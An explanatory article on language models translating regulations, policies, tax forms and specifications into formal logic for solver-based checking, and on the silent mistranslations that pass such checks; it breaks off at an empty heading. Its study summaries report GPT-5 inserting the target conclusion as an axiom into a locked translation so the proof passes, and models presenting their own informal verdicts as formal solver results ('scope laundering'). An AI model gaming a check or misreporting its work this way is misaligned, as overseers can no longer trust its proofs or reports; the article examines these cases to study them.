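# Errors that formal rules inherit from the language models that write them

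## What happens when a language model turns a rule into logic?

Autoformalization is the translation of natural-language text into a formal language by a machine. Today the machine is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A formal language has a fixed grammar and gives every well-formed expression one precise meaning, so a computer can work out what follows from it. The term arose in mathematics around 2018, where it meant turning theorems written in ordinary prose into statements that a proof-checking program accepts, and it has since spread. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues surveyed 81 papers in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* and found researchers in logic, planning and knowledge representation working on essentially the same task, many of them without using the word.

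The texts that organisations now ask models to turn into logic are often rules, such as regulations, company policies or software requirements. The rule as people wrote it is the *source text*, and its version in logic or code is the *formal rule*. A machine can then test something against the formal rule, such as a chatbot's answer, an action that an AI agent is about to take, or a program. Whatever it tests is the *checked output*.

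### Why organisations want rules in logic

Ordinary language leaves gaps that someone, usually the programmer, has to fill before a computer can apply a law. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* that two programmers may fill the same gap differently, so the law applies unevenly. They work through a European regulation on professional drivers' driving and rest times, which a recording device in the vehicle has to compute. Courts in Spain, France and Germany have already had to settle disputes over the regulation.

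A formal rule always gives the same result for the same input, so it treats like cases alike. Auditors can also inspect its text, which matters to banks and hospitals with a legal duty to show how they reached a decision. But most of the people bound by the rule cannot read it. Guintchev and colleagues add that a computed result may come without stated reasons, which public authorities must give. Some checkers partly address this objection by listing the rules that produced each verdict.

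Writing formal rules by hand takes experts a long time, so language models now do much of it. Amazon Web Services offers a checker that tests chatbot answers against a company's policies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents a monitor that blocks an AI agent's forbidden actions before they take effect. A language model can write the monitor's rules from plain-English instructions. In *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026), models turn tax forms into code. In *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), models write C programs and the specifications that a tool then tries to prove the programs meet.

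### From sentence to formula

An invented company policy makes the steps concrete: "A refund above $500 needs a manager's approval, unless the customer is a hospital." In logic it becomes

(amount > 500 and not hospital) implies approved.

An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If a bookshop is due an $800 refund that no manager has approved, the left side is true, because the amount exceeds 500 and the bookshop is not a hospital. The right side, "approved", is false, so the implication is false and the rule forbids the refund. If the same unapproved refund is due to a hospital instead, "not hospital" is false, which makes the left side false. The implication is then true whether or not a manager has approved the refund, so the rule permits it. Both results agree with the English sentence.

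*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes in detail a procedure for real policies, which run to many pages. The system first splits the document into passages, since models reason less reliably over long texts full of irrelevant material. For each passage, the model then picks out the statements that logic can express and declares a vocabulary of variables for them, each with a type and a description in plain language. The refund policy needs three variables. "Amount" is a number, and "hospital" and "approved" are each true or false.

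Choosing these variables settles part of the rule's meaning. The formula doesn't specify whether a veterinary clinic counts as a hospital, so whoever fills in the variable has to decide. The problem is smaller in mathematics, which has large libraries of ready-made definitions. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that where these definitions are missing, building them is the main work, and the target theorem can't be stated until they exist. A company's refund policy has no such library. One solution is to fix the vocabulary in advance. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) sketched a vocabulary for Texas traffic and wildlife law by hand, had a model extend it, edited the result, and included it in every prompt.

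With the vocabulary in place, the model writes each rule as a formula. The system of An and colleagues uses SMT-LIB, a standard notation for logic that puts each operator before the things it applies to and writes "if x, then y" as `(=> x y)`. The refund rule comes out as

`(=> (and (> amount 500) (not hospital)) approved)`

Models sometimes misplace a bracket or use a variable they never declared. A parser rejects such a formula, and the system returns the faulty lines to the model with the error message so it can try again. Amrollahi and colleagues allowed up to five tries per formula and found that this was enough to get one that parses. The loop corrects only syntax, so it would miss a formula with 5,000 where the policy has 500, because that formula still parses.

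Finally, the system merges the passages. One page of a policy may have produced the variable "amount" and another "refundValue" for the same thing, or both may use "amount" for different things. The system scores how similar the variables' meanings are, unifies those that seem to match, renames those that share a name by accident, and drops duplicate rules. Human review of the result is optional.

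*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) prompts the model to write a complete SMT-LIB file at once rather than piece by piece. The file must contain, in order, the declarations, the limits on possible values, each requirement as a named formula, and checks on the requirements singly and together.

An output must be in the same vocabulary as the rule before it can be checked. A chatbot's answer is in English, like the original rule, so a model has to translate it too, into premises and a conclusion. For example, "since your refund to the bookshop is $800, it needs approval" becomes the premises `amount = 800` and `not hospital`, and the conclusion `approved`. This step is easier for agents. Palumbo and colleagues build the facts from a log of the agent's messages and tool calls, so no model has to interpret a finished answer, but the log must be complete and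 correctly labelled.

### What the solver decides

The checking is often done by an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The theories are built-in rules for arithmetic, arrays and other common structures, so the formulas don't have to state that 800 is more than 500. The SMT-LIB initiative, started in 2003, promotes a common notation for the input to these solvers.

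A solver usually returns one of two verdicts, SAT or UNSAT. SAT means at least one assignment of values makes every formula true, and the solver can print it as an example. UNSAT means no such assignment exists. A solver can also fail to reach a verdict. The guide *Z3 API in Python* includes a problem for which Z3, a widely used solver, returns "unknown". This rarely happens with the kind of rules discussed here. Amrollahi and colleagues ran queries about the Texas statutes, and Z3 answered each one in under a second.

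SAT can be a good or bad result, depending on the question. To judge a single refund, a system gives the solver the rule and the facts of the case. The bookshop's unapproved $800 refund yields UNSAT because the facts and the rule cannot all be true, so the refund breaks the rule. The hospital's refund yields SAT.

Suppose the claim to be checked is that the policy requires approval for every refund above $1,000 to a customer that is not a hospital. The system can't test every amount, so it uses the solver to search for a counterexample. It gives the solver the rule, the conditions `amount > 1000` and `not hospital`, and the negation of the claim's conclusion, `not approved`. If the result is UNSAT, there is no counterexample among the infinitely many amounts, and the claim follows from the rule. The same method can compare two formal rules, which are equivalent if no case makes one true and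 the other false.

An and colleagues combine such queries into several findings about a chatbot's answer. The three most important are *Valid*, if the answer follows from the policy and the premises, *Invalid*, if it contradicts them, and *Satisfiable*, if they leave it open. Suppose an employee asks about an $800 refund without naming the customer, and the chatbot replies that the refund needs approval. This reply is only Satisfiable, because the customer could be a hospital. If the employee adds that the customer is a bookshop, the same reply becomes Valid.

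The middle finding, Satisfiable, can catch errors that are hard to see by reading. In one of their examples, a park charges $50 for entry, with a lower price in the low season, a senior discount, prepaid credits and a tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the reply correct. The solver found a counterexample in which a visitor buys $15 worth of credits for $9 and pays about $35.34 in all. Without credits the money falls short, so the system returns Satisfiable and shows both scenarios.

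### Other formal languages

SMT-LIB suits questions about all possible cases at once. Datalog, a rule language that came out of database querying, suits quick decisions about one case, and Palumbo and colleagues chose it for their monitor. A Datalog rule has its result on the left and its conditions on the right:

`Deny(r) :- Above500(r), not Hospital(r), not Approved(r).`

This rule denies refund r if it is above $500, the customer is not a hospital and no manager has approved it. Datalog treats every fact that it cannot derive as false, so if the customer's record is missing, it treats the customer as "not a hospital" and denies the refund. An SMT solver would leave open whether the customer is a hospital. The same English rule can therefore behave differently in two formal languages when information is incomplete.

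ACSL is a language for stating what a C program must do. It mainly uses function contracts, which are notes attached to functions. In a contract, a `requires` line states what must hold before the function runs, and an `ensures` line states what must hold afterwards. A function that pays out refunds could express the refund rule as `requires amount <= 500 || hospital || approved;`, where the double bars mean "or". The tool Frama-C derives logical conditions from the program and its contract and passes them to automatic provers such as Z3. A contract need not be complete; according to Frama-C's *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language*, how much it covers depends on what one wants to verify.

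Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program in which people or models state theorems and write proofs. A small core, the kernel, checks every proof. Mathematicians are its main users, but ordinary executable rules, such as the lines of a tax form, can also be written in Lean.

### What the proof covers

In all these languages, the machine establishes that the checked output satisfies the formal rule, but the user wants to know whether it satisfies the source text. The check answers that question only if the translation is *faithful*, meaning that the formal rule permits and forbids the same cases as the source text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes the same standard for security policies, requiring the text and the formal policy to agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach.

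Suppose the model had left out "not" and written (amount > 500 and hospital) implies approved. The formula still parses. Given the bookshop's unapproved $800 refund, the solver returns SAT, and the check passes it even though the company's policy forbids it. SAT is the correct result for that formula, but the formula misstates the policy.

Program verification has the same problem. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and a tool proves that the program meets it. But a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets the specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification's writer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A verifier cannot detect this omission because it isn't given the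 English requirement.

Researchers who build these systems mostly acknowledge this limit. Wang and colleagues call their proofs "specification-relative". Palumbo and colleagues assume that the formal policy is faithful, and warn that enforcement cannot recover a condition missing from it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) translates both a program and its specification into a language with mature proof tools, but does not call the result end-to-end verification because not all of those translations are proved correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), verification checks the program against the specification, and a human must approve the specification as a match for the requirement.

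A solver cannot check that second gap, because it needs a formula on both sides of a comparison and one side is English. Min and colleagues state that no sound automated method exists for checking a formalization directly against its informal source. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, goes further for software, stating that only the user, whose intention is not recorded in any file, can decide whether a specification is right. Mensfelt and colleagues therefore distinguish sameness of meaning from the computable test that stands in for it, such as resemblance to a version written by an expert. A formula can pass such a test and still have a different meaning.

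## What counts as a misreading, and why do many go unnoticed?

A *translation fault* is any difference in meaning between the formal rule and the source text. If the rule still parses, runs and looks plausible, the fault is a *silent misreading*, because it triggers no error message. Models also produce loud faults, such as a missing bracket or a call to a nonexistent function, which stop the program before it produces any result.

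Faults that produce an error message are easy to fix. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from the same kind of short policy text five times. Three drafts passed all six hidden test cases immediately, and the other two passed after the model fixed a syntax error. When the error message read only `expected ";"`, the model fixed the faulty drafts at the first request in 5 of 10 runs. When the message included the fix, it did so in all 10.

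A rule that compiles but has the wrong meaning produces no error message. *CrypFormBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes, includes two repair tasks. In one, the compiler rejects the description and reports why. In the other, the description compiles but violates a property it should have. Models did the first task fairly reliably, but most did poorly on the second, even though they were given both the faulty code and the intended logic.

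In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) had models translate French tax and benefit law into Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. One provision had an exception beginning "sauf s'il s'agit" ("except in the case of"). The model's code left out the exception and also broke Catala's grammar. A compiler reports only the grammar error.

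### Kinds of translation fault

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts unfaithful translations into four categories. Mistranslation gets a statement wrong, omission leaves one out, fabrication adds one that is not in the text, and contradiction produces statements that cannot all be true. Several of the subtypes come from an analysis of about 604,000 wrong translations by students, so people make those errors too.

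The table lists the faults that matter most for rules. P is a condition, Q is what the rule requires, E is an exception and R is a whole rule.

| Fault | Faithful | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | (P and not E) implies Q | P implies Q |
| Reversed implication | P implies Q | Q implies P |
| Wrong quantifier | for every x, P(x) | for at least one x, P(x) |
| Wrong scope | for every x, (P(x) implies Q) | (for every x, P(x)) implies Q |
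| Missing time limit | (P and day ≤ 30) implies Q | P implies Q |
| Wrong threshold | amount > 500 | amount > 5000 |
| Invented assumption | R | R and A, where A is not in the text |
| True whatever happens | P implies Q | P implies (Q or not Q) |

Scope errors are the hardest of these to see. A faithful formula for the rule "if any manager objects, the refund stops" checks each manager separately, so a single objection is enough. If the bracket is in the wrong place, the refund stops only when every manager objects, so nine objections out of ten would not stop it.

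A model can get a rule's time limits wrong even when the rest of the rule is right. For a French housing benefit, one of the models that Lorenzo and colleagues trained produced the correct amount, €8,181, and the correct start date, January 1, 2023. The experts' version stops applying on October 1, 2023, but the model's version runs to December 31, so it would apply that amount for three months too long. Some errors of this kind arose because the legal text in the sample contained no end date, and the model made one up.

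A set of rules can also end up forbidding nothing. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports translations of an Australian code for telephone companies into formal rules. The code lets a company close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation correctly included a permission for each case but left out the general prohibition on closing complaints, so a company that meets neither condition can close a complaint without breaking a rule. Another translation, from an early version of the prompt, turned permission into obligation, so the company had to close the complaint as soon as the customer consented.

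Horner and colleagues found another fault, which can't be seen in any single formula. The models gave the condition "has complied with clause (c)" a separate name, then didn't use that name when they translated clause (c). No fact could make the condition true, so the permission that depended on it never applied.

The effect of a contradiction depends on how the system uses the solver. Suppose a translation requires every refund to be both approved and not approved. If the system checks whether a particular refund is compatible with the rules, the solver returns UNSAT every time and the system blocks every refund, which someone will soon notice. If the system instead tests a claim by searching for a counterexample, it never finds one, so every claim passes, even an absurd one.

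### Do models bend the translation to fit the proof?

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models would alter a problem's premises to get a proof accepted. Lean checks the proof but not whether the premises are translated faithfully, so a model that writes both can do this. The researchers gave 303 short reasoning problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. Each model had to translate the premises and the conclusion into Lean, then prove the conclusion, disprove it or report that it could do neither. In some runs the model chose the answer freely. In others the researchers told it which answer to prove, right or wrong, and let it report failure. A third set of runs added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

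Depending on the condition, 87 to 99% of the outputs compiled. The researchers found no systematic cheating. When they asked for a proof of the wrong answer, the models mostly reported failure. Of 124 outputs that did prove a wrong answer, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged 95 to be faithful translations. A faithful translation can prove a wrong answer if the dataset itself is faulty, and eight of the problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label. Of the 29 unfaithful translations, 11 added common knowledge that the premises did not state. The hint seems to have made unfaithful translations more common among the wrong answers. They accounted for 17 of 49 with the hint and 12 of 75 without it.

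The results changed when the researchers split the work into two steps and locked the translation before the proof began. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added axioms (statements that the proof may take for granted) to the locked translation. In most of these cases, the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. A simple comparison of the files from the two steps reveals the added axioms.

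DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked text. It made its errors earlier, during translation. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs to connect Tokyo to those games, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as a statement about the games, which made it identical to the conclusion. The answer was correct and the proof was valid, and the judging model did not detect the substitution.

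That case suggests that the 29 are an undercount, because a right answer can hide an unfaithful translation. The judge also missed errors in the cases it did evaluate. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found an overlooked error in six, such as one predicate used in place of another.

### Three faulty refund rules

The refund policy shows what such faults do in practice. Its faithful formula is (amount > 500 and not hospital) implies approved. Here are three faulty versions:

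1. Exception dropped: amount > 500 implies approved.
2. Exception widened from hospitals to all businesses: (amount > 500 and not business) implies approved.
3. Implication reversed: approved implies (amount > 500 and not hospital).

All three parse, and each uses sensible variable names. The table shows what they do with six refunds, counting a hospital as a business.

| Refund | Policy | Exception dropped | Exception widened | Implication reversed |
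|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800, hospital, no approval | allows | blocks (wrong) | allows | allows |
| $800, bookshop, no approval | forbids | blocks | allows (wrong) | allows (wrong) |
| $800, private customer, no approval | forbids | blocks | blocks | allows (wrong) |
| $800, hospital, approved | allows | allows | allows | blocks (wrong) |
| $200, bookshop, approved | allows | allows | allows | blocks (wrong) |
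| $200, bookshop, no approval | allows | allows | allows | allows |

Dropping the exception makes the rule too strict. It never allows a refund that the policy forbids, but it delays refunds to hospitals. The rule with the widened exception is too permissive. It blocks nothing that the policy allows, but it lets any business receive a refund of any size without a manager's approval.

The reversed implication has "approved" on its left side, so it passes every refund without approval, whatever the amount. It also blocks an approved refund if the amount is $500 or less or the customer is a hospital. The policy depends on three yes-or-no facts (whether the amount is above $500, whether the customer is a hospital and whether a manager has approved), and the reversed rule still gives the correct result for four of the eight combinations. Someone who tries it on a few ordinary refunds could easily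 miss the error.

The faults also differ in who has a reason to report them. A hospital that isn't paid will call, and whoever takes the call can compare the decision with the policy. The bookshop that received $800 without approval has no reason to complain, and the company's records show a proper refund because the check passed. In a *false approval* like this one, the check passes something that the source text forbids or does not support. To find one, someone has to review the cases that passed.

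Complaints don't always expose a rule that is stricter than the policy, because someone has to know the policy well enough to see that the decision is wrong. A person who is refused a benefit by a computer may well assume that the law requires the refusal.

### Wrong translations that looked right

A small experiment shows how such faults get past a motivated reader. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had the January 2024 version of GPT-4 translate four English rules into a logic of obligations and permissions. Wiles ran the code, told the model what was wrong and asked for another version until the result seemed right. Three of the four accepted translations were wrong, and Wiles discovered this only while writing the paper.

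Under one rule, everyone who was blond or not wearing a tie had to leave the room. GPT-4 wrote a check whose two conditions had no effect, so it returned "true" for everybody. It also wrote four tests, and "true" was the correct answer for three of them. The exception was Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond, so her result should have been "false". Her result appeared first on the screen, but Wiles didn't notice the error. A follow-up question about a blond man without a tie then got the right answer by coincidence, which made the code look more reliable.

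The next faulty translation was of an office rule that if a manager is obliged to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. After three rounds of correction, the code checked whether the task was on a list but never checked whether the person was a manager. In a comment next to one test, GPT-4 had predicted no obligation because "Dave is not a manager", but the output directly below imposed the obligation.

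The last example looked the most impressive. GPT-4 fetched live orbital data to check that a satellite stays more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. But it measured distance along the Earth's surface, which ignores altitude, so two spacecraft above the same spot come out as zero metres apart even if one is 400 kilometres higher.

GPT-4 also made an easily noticed error in a warm-up example, where it called a function that does not exist, `ValidLicenseQ`, so the code could not run.

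Wiles presents the study as an existence proof. It covers four rules, one judge and a model nearly three years old, so it can't show how often such errors happen. But the reasons the errors lasted are not specific to GPT-4. The code was readable, it ran, and it agreed with most of the tests. All three faults also made the code too strict. It ordered out people who could stay, gave a secretary needless work and reported violations by satellites that were far enough away. These faults might have drawn complaints in use, but nobody was subject to the rules yet.

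### When does a text have one right reading?

The correct reading is clear in all these examples. "Above $500" does not mean "above $5,000", and Dave is not a manager. Much regulation is just as clear. *Catala* (2021), which introduced the language, points out that some areas of law leave little room for interpretation and essentially describe a computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that formally verifying legal reasoning is worthwhile if a meaningful part of the law is settled in this way, but concedes that other legal questions may have no uniquely correct formalization.

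Even experts who translate law by hand rarely produce the same rules. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders worked on the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked independently, about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on a common set of terms, 26 to 53% did. Some of the disagreement is stylistic, since one coder may split a provision into three rules where another writes one. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to decide what to compare a model's translation with. Only a court can give the authoritative reading, and only for provisions disputed before it.

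Differences of style disappear when one compares the rules' outcomes. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn ten provisions of European Union law into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". They then matched the conditions that meant the same thing and used a solver to list the combinations of facts on which two trees gave different results. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common for a useful comparison, about half gave different results in at least one case.

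One disagreement came from a plain error. The directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers against terms that they did not individually negotiate. A term counts as not individually negotiated if the supplier drafted it in advance, and a supplier who claims that the consumer did negotiate a term must prove it. The model Kimi K2.5 joined these conditions with "and", so the supplier must both have drafted the term in advance and fail to prove negotiation. Two other models used "or", which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct because the burden of proof is meant to protect the consumer, not to add a hurdle. Suppose a gym manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and cannot show that the customer negotiated it. Under Kimi's version, the directive would not protect the customer, because the clause was not drafted in advance.

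The models also disagreed about a clause whose meaning legal commentators dispute. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models took the exception to cover any use by the police, while four others took it to cover police use only if the data had been lawfully acquired. The European Commission, in its guidelines, reads the clause's syntax differently from civil-society groups, and Vernie and Grabmair take no side.

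Disputes over syntax can be expensive. Wiles recalls a 2017 case in which a missing comma in Maine's overtime law decided an appeal, and a dairy then paid its drivers $5 million.

Software requirements have gaps of the same kind. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) discusses a programming exercise that asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The exercise does not say what the answer should be if the second word is empty. The researchers had a model produce many specifications by way of two different languages. Most of those produced with one language required the answer "true" in this case, while most of those produced with the other required "false". Because the specifications within each language largely agreed, anyone who had used only one language would have had little reason to suspect that the exercise left the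 answer unspecified.

### What contracts leave unstated

A text can also have an obvious reading that doesn't strictly follow from its words. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a claim, and is labelled "entailment" if the claim follows from the passage, "contradiction" if the passage rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample by the solver's standard, under which a claim follows only if it has no counterexample.

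This changed 109 labels. Of these, 71 went from "entailment" to "neutral", 18 from "contradiction" to "neutral", and 14 from "neutral" to "entailment". The remaining six changed in other ways.

One passage, for example, lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept this, but strictly it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the passage doesn't say that it does.

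The strict standard changed 109 labels, probably 22% of the sample, though the paper's counts are inconsistent. The text gives 400 relabelled examples, which would make the share 27%, but the final labels add up to 500: 153 entailments, 52 contradictions and 295 neutral. The researchers then added examples with the missing assumption filled in, for a total of 610. They report that "neutral" makes up 48% of the data, which matches 295 out of 610, so 500 is probably the size of the sample before the additions.

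People find the strict standard hard to apply as well. Two annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.627, where 1 is perfect agreement and the score corrects for agreement by chance. They mostly disagreed over whether a claim was entailed or neutral, which depends on whether it needs an assumption that the passage does not state. A logician settled these cases.

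Five models then labelled the examples directly and also translated each passage and claim into logic so that Z3 could determine the label. If the code failed to run, the model had three attempts to repair it.

| Model | Correct when labelling directly | Correct with Z3 | Code still unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
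| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Only Claude did better with the solver. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%, so the solver route was of no use with the three weakest translators. Llama's result may be even worse, because the paper elsewhere reports an error rate of 63.2% for it, which would leave 36.8% correct.

Using Z3 changed the kind of error the models made, which accuracy alone doesn't show. When GPT-OSS labelled directly, it treated a neutral claim as entailed in 17.4% of all examples. These are false approvals, since the contract does not support the claim. With Z3, the rate fell to 8.2% for GPT-OSS and from 25.9% to 12.6% for Qwen. But both models missed more claims that do follow from the contract, with the rate rising from 6.5% to 18.1% for GPT-OSS and from 1.3% to 14.9% for Qwen. The check became more cautious because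 the solver uses only what is in the formula, which can leave out things that any lawyer would take for granted.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues told the models to write those things into the formula, but the models also added things that nobody had agreed to. In one example, a passage that obliges each party to return all materials on request is paired with the claim that the recipient may keep some confidential information afterwards. The model's translation added several axioms with no basis in the passage, including permissions and a clause that remains in force after the contract ends. A solver treats such axioms as if they were sentences of the contract.

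The researchers also asked the models to work out the solver's verdict from the formulas. This raised accuracy above the solver's for all five, to 83% for Claude. But the models often reported a verdict that Z3 did not give for the same formulas, in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding unusable code). Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". The models had reasoned informally, using their own assumptions, and presented the result as formal.

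### Mistranslations and unauthorised choices

A mistranslation conflicts with the source text, and anyone who compares the two carefully can show it. Kimi's "and" in the unfair-terms directive is a mistranslation, as is a refund rule that omits the hospital exception. An unauthorised choice occurs when the text allows several readings and the model picks one without anyone's approval. The refund policy never mentions veterinary clinics, so a system that treats one as a hospital is making new policy rather than misreading the existing one.

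Strictly, both are translation faults, because a formal rule that settles a case the text leaves open does not match the text. But they need different remedies. A reviewer who knows the policy can correct a mistranslation, whereas in the clinic example the reviewer has nothing to correct until someone with authority over the policy decides how to settle the case.

A better model would make fewer mistranslations, but that would not stop it from hiding ambiguity in a rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A judge would weigh competing definitions and give reasons for choosing one. A model that simply answers hides the other readings and presents its choice as a fact. In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), the legal scholar Hildebrandt raises a related objection to law written as code,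 which she says will "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". Normally a legislature, an official and a court do these things separately, and each step can be challenged.

Lorenzo and colleagues note that Catala makes the programmer commit to one interpretation, and that working it out in full reveals gaps and inconsistencies, which is a reason to force the choice. But Catala's designers meant lawyers and programmers to write the code together, so a lawyer is present when the choice comes up. A model working alone can choose an interpretation without leaving any record that it did so.

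Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to return such choices to a person. When a claim comes out as neutral, the solver can search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would decide it, and a lawyer can accept or reject them. For an $800 refund to a veterinary clinic, the missing assumption would be that the clinic is, or is not, a hospital. The manager responsible for the policy can decide which is right without reading any logic.

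## How often do models mistranslate rules?

Published error rates range from zero to three in four translations. They vary partly because studies use different texts and models, and partly because researchers judge faithfulness in different ways. They may run a translation on cases with known answers, compare it with an expert's version, or have people or another model read it. A rate is hard to interpret without the name of the model, the date and the method of judging.

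### Tax forms, where the answers are known

Tax forms give the clearest measurement, because accountants have already worked out the right result for sample returns. In October 2026, Han and colleagues published their translations of 26 US federal and state forms into Lean. Each line or box on a form, which they call a cell, became one small function, and the whole program has more than 10,000 lines of code. They chose forms over statutes because the official instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers and leave little to interpret, which makes forms among the easiest legal texts to translate.

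A script first extracted the cells from each form and created an empty function for each cell. The researchers checked this step by hand and found no errors. A model then received the form, its instructions and the empty functions, and filled in the calculations. The researchers scored the programs on TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 returns written by certified accountants. A return counted as correct only if every compared cell matched.

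In the "one pass" condition, the researchers ran this test on the model's first version of the program. In two other conditions, the model could first repair its program using returns that were separate from the test returns and that people had written for the free tax program OpenTaxSolver. Under "self-debugging", the model was shown what went wrong when its program ran and could revise any part of it. Under Law&Order, the researchers' own method, the system found the cells whose values differed from the human-written return and had the model rewrite only those. Both kinds of repair could continue for up to 20 rounds before the researchers froze the program and tested it.

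| Tax year | Model | One pass | After self-debugging | After Law&Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2025 | Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 2025 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2025 | GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
| 2025 | Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
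| 2024 | GPT-6 | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| 2024 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| 2024 | GPT-5.5 | 29.4% | 72.5% | 35.3% |

All of these models date from 2026, yet their one-pass scores for tax year 2025 range from 0 to 95%. Opus 5.5's score also varied by tax year, from 92.2% of returns right for 2024 to 52.5% for 2025. One possible reason is that the 2025 forms contain new deductions, while programs for the 2024 forms had been public for longer and may have been in the training data.

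Repair usually helped, but self-debugging lowered GPT-6's score on the 2024 forms from 100% to 86.3% and Opus 5.5's from 92.2% to 76.5%. A change that makes the program agree with one set of returns can break it for another.

The percentages don't all refer to the same number of returns. The 2024 scores fit a total of 51 (92.2% is 47 of 51), but the 2025 translation scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits a total of 40. GPT-6's 95% would then be 38 of 40 returns. The paper's abstract compares Law&Order's 100% with 66% for the most advanced model, but GPT-6 scored that 66%, which fits 33 of 50, by filling in returns directly, with web search and no translation into Lean. The translation scores to compare are 95% before repair and 100% after, a difference of perhaps two returns.

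The repair prompts also contained a hint about the test, an instruction to round to whole dollars only on TaxCalcBench returns and to keep the cents elsewhere. The test returns stayed hidden, but the hint may have raised the scores after repair.

A program can get a perfect score and still contain errors in branches that no return reaches. Branches are alternative paths for different taxpayers, and a rule often has several. In the 2025 program, the deduction for state and local taxes has a limit of $40,000, which shrinks once income passes $500,000 but never falls below $10,000. A return with an ordinary income uses only the $40,000 figure. The repair returns, at most two per form, reached about 94% of the cells but only 44% of the branches. The test returns reached about 73% of the branches.

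To compare the formulas themselves, Han and colleagues drew 50 cells at random from the programs Opus 5.5 had written. For each cell, they had the coding agent Claude Code try to prove in Lean that it gives the same result as the reference version for every input, or find an input on which the two differ. Claude Code proved 43 equivalent and found a difference in the other seven. The researchers inspected these seven by hand and found that six were errors by Opus 5.5 and one was an error in the reference, which gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions say $200,000.

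Six of the 50 cells were faulty, or 12%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 24%. One of the six concerns a Virginia form that grants an exemption for a spouse aged 65 or over. Opus 5.5's program looks up the date of birth under the label `SpouseDOB`, but the input file has a colon after the name, so the program never finds the date and a spouse born in 1956 doesn't get the exemption. The couple would pay too much, even though the model had apparently understood the rule.

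The number of faulty rules found by the proofs can differ widely from the number of wrong results in the test returns, because a fault in a rare branch may never affect anyone while one in a central cell can make most results wrong. On the 2024 forms, after Law&Order repair, 91.4% of GPT-5.5's cell values were right but only 35.3% of its returns were. This was mainly because it had mistranslated the line that computes the refund, which made every return with a refund wrong.

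### When someone has to read the translation

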